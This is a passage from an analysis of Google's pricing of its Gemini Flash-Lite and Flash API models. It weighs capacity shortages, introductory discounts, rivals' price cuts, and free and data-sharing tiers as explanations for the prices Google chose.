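Price is only one way Google allocates its capacity. Asked in April how he chose between projects, Pichai said he started with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, needed to develop leading models. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. Flash-Lite's API customers compete for Cloud's share with companies that rent TPUs or use larger Gemini models.

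Raising Flash-Lite's price may also have freed little capacity in total. A small model uses less computing per token than Flash or Pro, so a company that only wanted to reduce the load would start with the larger models. Google raised the price of Flash by much more in dollar terms in May, but in March it kept Pro's price the same and set a higher price for its newest small model.

The half-price offers on Flash are harder to reconcile with a shortage. Pichai said in July that Google was supply-constrained, yet by August it was selling 3.6 and 3.7 Flash at half price, which would normally attract more traffic. Google may have wanted developers to leave 3.5 Flash, which it excluded from the offer and began rerouting in October. Each model in service needs its own share of chips, so retiring one can free capacity. New data centres may also have eased the shortage for Flash, since API traffic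 grew by 40% in the following quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their small models' prices deeply between July and October. Cuts that deep would have been unlikely if all three companies had faced an equally severe shortage. The shortage may have been worse at Google, or its rivals may have wanted market share more. Scarcity plausibly explains a high price in March, but it explains less well why Google kept that price until December.

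### Winning developers for Google Cloud

Google could also make money by selling Flash-Lite cheaply if its users later bought other services. Pichai said in July that more than 2,000 enterprises had each processed over 100 billion tokens in the past year. The marketplace in the example workload would just pass that threshold, with 102 billion tokens a year, but would pay only $33,000 for them at 3.1 Flash-Lite's list price. Google Cloud signs individual contracts worth more than $1 billion. Google could give up all its profit on a small customer's tokens and recover the money if the customer later moved its databases or security systems to Google Cloud.

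Alphabet's figures give this idea some support. Pichai said in February that customers who use Google's AI products buy 1.8 times as many Google Cloud products as those who don't. Customers were also exceeding their initial spending commitments, by more than 30% in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 50% by the second quarter of 2026. But large companies tend to buy more of everything, including AI, so the comparison doesn't establish that a cheap model caused customers to buy the other products.

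The free tier is the clearest example of Google giving up revenue to attract developers. In May, CostBench's *Google Gemini API Free Plan 2026* (2026) listed the 3.1 Flash-Lite preview among the models developers could use for free. In return, Google gets to use their data. Strict usage limits keep Google's costs down and give developers a reason to pay once their product has customers.

Google makes a similar exchange with some paying customers through its invitation-only Contributor tier, which halves the price if they let Google use their data. Batch gives the same discount without requiring them to share data. Google chooses whom to invite to the Contributor tier, so it can offer the discount to customers whose data is most useful. The tier is therefore better evidence that Google values certain data than that it sells tokens below cost to win cloud customers.

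The introductory prices for Flash look more like an attempt to win business. Developers can build a product at half price and may stay when the discount ends, since changing models takes work. Google Cloud customers get the discount as credits. If they can use those credits only for Google's services, the offer also encourages them to buy more from Google Cloud.

Google has not made a similar offer on 3.1 Flash-Lite. If its main aim were to attract developers with a cheap basic model, it would probably have kept the new Flash-Lite near $0.10/$0.40 or matched its rivals' price cuts in the autumn. Google Cloud's rising margin also suggests that the company wasn't giving up much profit to gain customers, though Flash-Lite is too small a part of the business for its margin to show in the overall figure.

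Since September, Google has reserved 2.5 Flash-Lite for existing users. This is even harder to explain as an attempt to win developers with low prices, because a company doing that would normally give newcomers the best deal.
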